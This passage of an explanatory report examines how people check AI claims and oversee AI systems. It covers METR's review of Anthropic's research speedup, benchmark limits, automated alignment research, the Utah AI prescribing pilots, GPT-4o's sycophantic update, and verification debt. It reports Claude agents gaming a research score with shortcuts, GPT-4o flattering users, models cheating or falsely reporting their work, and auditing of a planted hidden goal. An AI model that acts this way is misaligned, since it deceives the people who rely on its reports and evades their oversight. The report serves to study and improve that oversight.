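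Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind and helped write the 2025 paper, objects that Cammarata defines a single meaning too loosely and that several of the examples still look polysemantic (IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*). Nanda also doubts that explaining neurons one by one gives a complete picture, because a neuron that looks harmless could contribute to a dangerous plan in combination with others. Errors also accumulate across a circuit. If 90% of explanations are correct and errors are independent, there is only a 12% chance that every explanation in a 20-neuron circuit is correct.

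In November, Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* separately reported that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once. Because two teams agree, the finding is less likely to be one researcher's overgenerous reading. But so far the main support for the new claim is that people find the explanations convincing, as was the case for autoencoders in 2023. A test like Google DeepMind's would provide stronger evidence. Researchers could also write down an explanation, use it to predict how the neuron will respond to new text, and then switch the neuron off to see whether the model's behaviour changes as expected.

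### Reviewing a company's claims about its own models

Interpretability researchers can at least study open models. Claims about a company's own models and research often depend on data that outsiders can't see.

METR's early reviews mainly assessed the written argument. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined the claim that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. METR acknowledged at the time that its methods would not be robust against a developer that tried to game the review. In May 2026, METR found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the risk from automated research was low. Its objections included the staff survey's small size, the wording of the questions, and earlier evidence that people answer such questions poorly. Even if the 16 respondents had been a random sample and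 had all agreed, up to about 17% of the staff could still have disagreed.

METR's assessment of whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, published on November 5, 2026, used far more internal evidence. Faster progress matters for safety because it leaves less time to check each model before it helps build the next. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI compresses two years of progress into one, and that the company said in August it did not believe its models had reached it.

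METR's researchers had access to benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on computing and staffing, and about 15 interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. The main published evidence is an index of benchmark scores, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

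Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) describes METR's own doubts about the ratio of 1.9. The index covers tasks that are easy to verify, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. Progress may also have been unusually slow in the comparison period. If the normal pace was 25% higher than in that period, for example, the ratio would fall to about 1.5.

The cause of the acceleration is harder to check than its size. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it, and estimated that Anthropic's use of AI accounted for about 80% of it. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* recounts that in informal polls, staff who used the best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive. METR treated these polls as very weak evidence because people had answered with little thought, and because one person's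 faster work doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor.

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR was allowed to disclose what access it had, that redactions existed, and whether its conclusions depended on them. Outsiders can't reconstruct even the published index from released models. Adding unreleased models raised the estimated speedup from about 1.7 to 1.9. With public models alone, someone could still argue that the pace had not changed apart from one jump.

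In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued that revealing exactly what drives the speedup would be commercially harmful and help others go faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR. This is a reasonable argument against full publication, but a weaker one against letting a second independent group see the same evidence. Zvi Mowshowitz suggests that Congress should demand the full report.

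In an amended securities filing on November 10, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold in its safety policy. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. Anthropic thus changed a claim about its research speed about three months after publishing it. The revision doesn't show whether the models are dangerous, which is a separate question that takes much longer to answer.

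A separate arrangement, announced on October 15, gives METR more regular access to Anthropic. METR's embedded staff can publish findings without Anthropic's approval, and may publicly question redactions as long as they don't reveal the redacted material. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Other reviewers have less access, and some need permission to publish. Anthropic also chooses its reviewers, which could bias the reviews even when reviewers have all the data they want.

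### Running out of tests

Companies used to support many safety claims by showing that a model failed at tasks it would need to master to be dangerous. This check is convenient because a failure is visible immediately, but it stops working when models pass.

METR measures a model's ability by its *time horizon*, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months and reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. The paper's full title adds that capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

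One difficulty is that comparing models with people on long tasks is slow and expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost over a million dollars. Ten people working full time would need eight weeks. At the current pace, the length of task that models complete half the time would grow from 27 to 32 hours in about four weeks, so models would be completing half of such tasks before the human testers had finished.

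The measurements also become less precise when only a few tasks are hard enough to challenge a model. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's range for one model ran from 5 to 66 hours in April 2026.

Nine days after METR's November update, ErnestScribbler (2026) published an outside reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. It examined how the results are affected by uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but counting failed human attempts raised the time horizons by 28% to 47%. Stronger people may have attempted the harder tasks, and testing for this possible bias requires data that METR has not released. AI wrote nearly all the code for the reanalysis, which suggests that outside checks can take little human work when the data are available.

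Tasks with automatic scoring may also differ from real research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents completed 46% of real research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure was 35%. By that measure the agents' horizon is well below METR's 27 hours, though the comparison is rough because the models, tasks and estimates of human time all differ. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmark makers favour clear-cut tasks because a computer can score them, and that the resulting charts greatly overstate what AI can do in practice. But OpenAI's and METR's figures both show rapid improvement, so the gap may delay a dangerous level of ability more than it prevents one.

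### Handing safety research to AI

If AI can do more and more research, it might also do the research that makes AI safe. Jan Leike, who led alignment work at OpenAI and later at Anthropic, argues in *Why I'm Optimistic About Our Alignment Approach* (2022) that evaluating research is generally much easier than doing it. People would then only need to recognise the best safety research when an AI produces it, rather than produce it themselves. They could spend their time reviewing, with other AI models helping to find mistakes. The debate over Wentworth's objections, described earlier, is about how generally evaluating research is easier than doing it.

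In *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that how hard research is to evaluate depends on its type. The easiest type aims to improve a number, such as a benchmark score. Ordinary experimental science is harder because reviewers have to judge whether an experiment supports its interpretation, though they can repeat it or ask for another. Conceptual research is the hardest. It includes arguments about which goals future systems might have and whether a safety plan would still work on them. Experiments and formal proofs can't settle most of these arguments today, and experts often disagree.

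Carlsmith is more hopeful about the first two types, and suggests using them to make progress on the third. For example, automated experiments could improve people's methods for evaluating AI's reasoning. People can also examine how an AI reached a conclusion, in addition to the conclusion. This plan depends on the experimental work succeeding before anyone has to rely on the conceptual work.

Critics worry that conceptual work could be wrong but persuasive enough to pass review. Wentworth expects plausible but inadequate work, which he calls "slop", to be a bigger danger than deliberate sabotage. The problem is worst when good ideas are rare. Suppose an AI writes 1,000 proposals, 20 of them sound, and reviewers accept 90% of the sound ones and 10% of the others. They will accept 18 sound proposals and 98 unsound ones. If training on reviewers' approval makes the unsound proposals convincing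 enough that half of them pass, reviewers will accept 490 of those, and fewer than 4% of accepted proposals will be sound.

If a second panel's errors were unrelated to those of the first, it would cut the unsound proposals from 98 to about 10 and leave 16 sound ones. It would help much less if both panels fell for the same persuasive mistake. The history of the cat and car neuron suggests that experts can share a mistake even without AI or any intent to mislead. If Cammarata is right, specialists shared a mistaken interpretation of the neuron for six years, in a field where anyone could run an experiment.

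### Experiments with automated safety researchers

So far, most experiments have tested the type of research that is easiest to score. In *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 an open problem: how to train a strong model with answers from a weaker and less accurate one. The problem is a stand-in for people supervising AI that is more capable than they are. The score was

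gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) ÷ (best possible score − teacher's score)

The student is the strong model after learning from the weak teacher, and the best possible score is the strong model's score after training on correct answers instead. If the teacher scores 60, the student 75 and the best possible score is 80, the student has recovered 15 of the 20 points between the teacher's score and the best possible score, or 0.75 of the gap.

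Human researchers spent seven days on existing methods and recovered 0.23. The Claude models worked for five more days, or about 800 combined hours, and recovered 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000. Their best method recovered 0.94 on new mathematics problems but only 0.47 on new programming problems. When Anthropic tried the approach on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, it found no statistically significant improvement.

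The models also tried to raise the score without solving the problem. In one case, a model ignored the teacher and had the student choose the most common answer, because that was usually correct. In another, a model ran programs against tests to find out which were right. People could catch these tricks and exclude the results because the problem was well defined and the tricks were easy to recognise once someone looked.

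Other researchers deliberately train a flaw into a model so that they know the correct answer in advance. For *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025), Anthropic had an AI agent investigate a model with a planted hidden goal. The agent identified the root cause in 13% of attempts, and in 42% when another agent combined the findings of many parallel investigations. This method gives an exact score within hours, but a flaw that arises on its own may look quite different from a planted one.

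METR's November update included work that needs more judgement. Models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The staff were not fooled, but they were judging poor work in their own speciality. The danger critics describe would come later, when models produce work good enough to seem useful.

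Models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, which is a problem for plans to have AI review conceptual safety research. Researchers could test human and AI reviewers on a mix of old arguments that are now known to have held up or failed. However, AI safety has few settled arguments, and the training data of current models may already show how those arguments turned out.

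## Overseeing AI systems while their errors are still hidden

When true answers arrive late, people act on many AI answers before anyone can tell which are wrong. For a system that runs at a steady pace,

outstanding answers = answers per day × feedback latency in days

Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 medical recommendations a day, and it takes 180 days to learn whether each one was right. The system will have made 180,000 recommendations before the first result arrives. If 2% are wrong, that is 3,600 errors. Fixing the system on day 180 protects new patients but comes too late to prevent those errors.

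### What an early audit can find

An expert can start checking a random sample on the first day. If 2% of recommendations are wrong, the chance that n checks include at least one error is

1 − 0.98^n

This passes 95% at 149 checks, which would take about 25 hours at ten minutes each. The number of checks required hardly depends on how many recommendations the system makes.

The calculation assumes that the auditor can recognise an error without knowing the outcome. An auditor who recognises half the errors needs 299 checks, and one who recognises a tenth needs 1,497. If experts share the system's mistake, no number of checks will reveal it. An audit in 1988 would probably have approved prescriptions for the heart drugs described earlier, because doctors believed that suppressing extra heartbeats saved lives.

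A single error is also weak evidence of how common errors are. One error in 149 checks is consistent with any error rate from about 0.02% to 3.7%.

Faults can also start later, for example after an update, so auditing has to continue. With ten checks a day, an auditor would find the first error after five days on average and within 15 days in 95% of cases. The system would make about 300 errors in 15 days, compared with 3,600 before the outcomes arrived.

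### Utah's prescribing pilots

On October 5, 2026, Nolla Health began using AI in Utah to prescribe acne medicines without a doctor writing the prescription. Patients scan their faces with an app and enter their medical history, and the AI picks from eight creams and gels. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) describes three stages of oversight. For the first 100 patients, a physician must approve each prescription before a pharmacy receives it. The AI then prescribes for another 400 patients on its own, and a physician reviews those prescriptions weekly. After that, a physician reviews at least 10% of prescriptions each month. KDXU's *Utah First to Launch Acne A.I. Prescriptions* describes a stricter schedule, with daily reviews and then weekly samples, but the state's account matches HealthDay's.

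The patient limits don't guarantee enough time for harm to appear. If 20 people signed up each day, the first 500 patients would join within 25 days. Acne creams often need two or three months to take full effect, so monthly sampling could begin before anyone knew whether the first patients' treatments had worked.

The company also can't move on until physicians agree with the AI at least 95% of the time, according to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The AI must also never miss a "hard stop", a rule that makes it refuse a case or pass it to a person, for example if the patient is pregnant. But agreement is only immediate feedback, and it is noisy. If physicians agreed in 95 of 100 cases, the true rate could be from about 89% to 98%.

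Physicians also disagree with each other. In an earlier Utah pilot, the company Doctronic used AI to recommend renewing existing prescriptions. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the first physician to review the recommendations agreed with 91% of them, and a second physician accepted about two-thirds of the other 9%. An auditor who objected as often as the first physician would flag about 13 of the 149 recommendations in the example above, although only about three would be wrong.

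How well Nolla's checks work depends on the type of harm:

- The most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. These usually appear soon, and patients have weekly check-ins, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*.
- A side effect that strikes one patient in 1,000 has only a 39% chance of appearing at all among the first 500.
- If the AI mistakes another skin disease for acne, the error may take months to show. A physician might spot it in the photographs, but in the last stage physicians may look at only a tenth of the cases.

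A 10% sample is also weak when there are few prescriptions. If 2% are wrong, a sample of 100 out of 1,000 has an 87% chance of including an error, but a sample of 20 out of 200 has only a 33% chance. Setting a minimum number of checks would fix this.

The strongest protection is that Nolla's AI can't prescribe anything very dangerous. It isn't allowed to order any pills, including isotretinoin, an acne drug that can cause birth defects. If a severe reaction occurs, the company must report it within 24 hours and return to full human review.

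The state has corrected one weakness in the Doctronic pilot. Originally, the AI could move to lighter oversight after 250 prescriptions in total, so common drugs could have filled the quota before physicians had reviewed many prescriptions for rarer ones. Now each group of drugs needs its own 250 prescriptions. The state also removed two drugs from the list, including flecainide, which had increased deaths in the heart trial described earlier.

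### The ChatGPT update that users liked

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it had made the model sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the model flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

Before releasing the update, OpenAI relied mainly on automated tests and a trial with a small number of users, which measured their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between answers and how they used the model. Both generally looked good. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update. The biggest mistake, according to Willison (2025), was that OpenAI gave the test and trial results more weight than the testers' judgement.

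OpenAI had also added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training reward. Users' approval was therefore part of both the training and the check, so the check was likely to miss problems that approval had caused. A larger trial would have measured approval more precisely without showing whether the advice was good. The shopping chatbots described earlier had the same problem in an experiment.

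The release began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. OpenAI monitored usage and feedback, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. That night, staff changed the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI quickly noticed the chatbot's flattery because it is visible in the text, but the consequences take much longer to appear. Someone who quit a job because the chatbot encouraged them to might not know for months whether that was a mistake, and OpenAI might never find out.

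About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If OpenAI had released the update to 1% of them first, at most about 5 million people would have been exposed that weekend. But the earlier trial had also been small and had missed the fault, so a small release helps only if someone looks for the right problem. OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy and promised to block releases over bad behaviour even when the only evidence is a proxy or testers' judgement.

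### Anthropic's 14-day wait

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company will hold back each new frontier model for 14 days before using it to make future models more capable. He recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days for the industry, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

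The main purpose of the wait is to slow a cycle in which each model helps build the next. Even if every other step were instantaneous, a 14-day wait would allow at most 26 generations a year, and a wait of 60 to 90 days would allow at most four to six.

The wait could also reveal some faults. Two weeks is long enough to notice that a model cheats on programming tasks or gives false reports of its work. OpenAI noticed sycophancy within a few days. Safety and security research is exempt from the wait, so staff can use the model for that work in the meantime. If they gave it 1,000 tasks a day, a fault that affects one task in 5,000 would have a 94% chance of occurring at least once during the two weeks, though someone would still have to recognise it. The chance would fall to 13% for a fault that affects one task in 100,000.

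Two weeks is too short to reveal faults whose effects appear only in the next model, which may take months to train. The wait would also miss faults that depend on conditions that don't arise in that time, and faults that the model hides when it detects a test. Waiting also doesn't help unless someone is checking for faults. Anthropic's filter for contractors' traffic, described earlier, was off for eleven months before the company disclosed the problem.

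How people use the time therefore matters as much as its length. Amodei said that a separate delay of at least six weeks before training Anthropic's next model had helped staff find and fix over 18,000 security issues. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that outsiders can't verify such delays and that Anthropic decides which research counts as safety work. An independent evaluator with access to Anthropic's computing records could check both the delays and how Anthropic classifies its research.

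### Verification debt

A model that helps build its successor is one case of the wider problem of people building on results that nobody has checked. *Managing Verification Debt* (Celik and Al-Hashimi, November 2026) defines *verification debt* as the checking still needed before anyone can rely on a result. An unchecked idea becomes a debt only when someone uses it to support a later claim or decision. The idea may well be true, but if it is false, every later step that relies on it adds to the work of correcting it.

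Suppose an AI system analyses patient records and concludes that a protein causes a disease. A company then looks for a drug that blocks the protein. The table shows how much money the company loses if it discovers after each step that the analysis was wrong. The laboratory price is Naughton's estimate for testing 50 designs, and the other figures are illustrative.

| Step | Cost of the step | Total lost if the error comes to light after it |
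|---|---|---|
| AI analyses patient records | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Laboratory tests 50 protein designs | $12,000 | $17,000 |
| Company tests the best designs in cells | $60,000 | $77,000 |
| Company tests one design in animals | $300,000 | $377,000 |

Suppose independently repeating the analysis costs $8,000, and the original has a 10% chance of being wrong. Checking it before the animal tests avoids an expected loss of $30,000, so the check is worthwhile at that stage.

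Sometimes it is better to delay the check. Suppose there is a 50% chance that none of the 50 designs binds and the company abandons the project. Waiting for the laboratory results saves $4,000 on average, because half the time the company never needs the check. Waiting also risks wasting the $12,000 laboratory test on the wrong protein, but that expected loss is $1,200, so the company should test the designs first and then check the analysis before going further.

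Celik and Al-Hashimi call such points *decision gates*. Before a project passes one, someone has to check the results that the next stage depends on or explicitly accept the risk of leaving them unchecked. They propose keeping a map of the project that links each claim to its sources, assumptions and tests. The map also records who checked each claim and when the next check is due. If a claim turns out to be false, researchers can use the map to find everything that depends on it.

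Such a map is more valuable when several results build on each earlier one. If each result leads to three new ones in the next round, an error in the first result affects three others after one round, 12 after two and 39 after three. Mathematicians may soon face this problem. In October 2026, OpenAI released more than 700 AI-generated manuscripts at different stages of verification, and some later had to be revised or withdrawn.

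Nobody has yet tested whether these maps reduce errors enough to justify the work of maintaining them. Celik and Al-Hashimi acknowledge that a polished diagram can make a weak argument look strong, and that a recorded check may have been superficial. They also warn that claims can support each other in a circle, as when AI agents rely on each other's output.

### Five ways to limit the damage

The table applies five responses to the system that makes 1,000 recommendations a day. For the last row, each error costs $1,000 to compensate.

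| Response | Effect | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Release to 1% of users for 180 days | 36 errors outstanding instead of 3,600 | 178,200 people go without a recommendation |
| Random audit | 95% chance of including an error in the first 149 checks | About 25 hours of expert time |
| Hold back irreversible steps | People can still correct most errors | Some of the most valuable uses have to wait |
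| Record predictions in advance | No fewer errors at first, but people can score the results | A few hours of planning, plus following up patients |
| Liability until resolution | People harmed by an error can claim compensation | About $20 per recommendation |

A staged release limits harm even when nobody can recognise the errors early, whereas an audit can't limit harm from errors the auditors don't recognise. But each stage has to last at least as long as real outcomes take to arrive if they are to inform the next stage. When outcomes take ten years, the first stage would have to last ten years too, so developers would have to rely on audits or surrogate outcomes instead.

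Holding back irreversible steps works best when they are easy to separate from a system's other actions. OpenAI had kept the old model and could restore it, but it couldn't take back advice that people had already followed. The Utah Office of AI Policy applies the principle to whole uses of AI by being less willing to allow a trial if errors would do more harm or be harder to undo.

Before release, a developer can write down what results it expects, what would count as failure and when someone will check. This makes it harder to explain away a bad result later. It might also have exposed the gap in OpenAI's tests, because listing the ways the update could fail would have given someone a reason to ask how to detect sycophancy. The developer also has to record who received which recommendation, or it won't be able to use the outcomes when they arrive.

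Liability gives a company a reason to prevent errors that outsiders can't see yet. In Utah, each AI prescription goes out under a physician's licence. Companies must carry malpractice insurance for AI errors or insure themselves, and patients keep their right to sue. But TechTarget reports that the law professor Michelle Mello found Doctronic's contract unclear about the company's accountability if AI errors injure patients.

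Long delays make liability harder to enforce. The company in the example needs $3.6 million in reserve for undiscovered errors with a 180-day delay and $73 million with a ten-year delay, and in the second case it may have closed before the claims arrive. Insurance that stays in force after a company closes would help, but an insurer has to set the price before anyone knows the error rate. Catalini and colleagues tried to account for this problem by making the cost of checking rise with latency.

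Liability may also leave some victims without compensation. thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* quotes Amodei arguing that AI companies should pay for harm when they fail to take reasonable care, and that obeying safety regulations should not protect them from lawsuits. Under that standard, a company that took reasonable care would owe nothing for an error nobody could have foreseen. Amodei also says that liability isn't enough without regulation.

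### When waiting does more harm than good

The main objection to this caution is that people lose the benefits of AI in the meantime. Nolla says the average wait for a dermatologist in Utah is 61 days, and 11 counties have none. Delay can also do permanent harm, since untreated acne can leave scars.

Whether to wait depends on how the benefit of a correct recommendation compares with the harm from a wrong one. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a system's error rate is 2% and a 10% chance that it is 30%, which makes the expected error rate 4.8%. An immediate full release then does more good than harm on average if the harm from an error is less than about 20 times the benefit of a correct recommendation (95.2 ÷ 4.8).

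If errors are more harmful than that, a release to 1% of users is better because it does only 1% of the harm and provides almost the same information. Results from 149 patients would arrive about two weeks later than with a full release, which adds little to the 180-day delay.

A week of dry skin is far less than 20 times as bad as successful acne treatment is good, which supports Utah's decision not to wait longer. Wrongly renewing a dangerous heart drug could easily exceed that threshold. The comparison requires evidence of both benefits and harms, but pilots often collect evidence of harms first. About three months into the Doctronic pilot, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. It also had no robust evidence of benefits, because it had scheduled most of those measurements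 for later phases.
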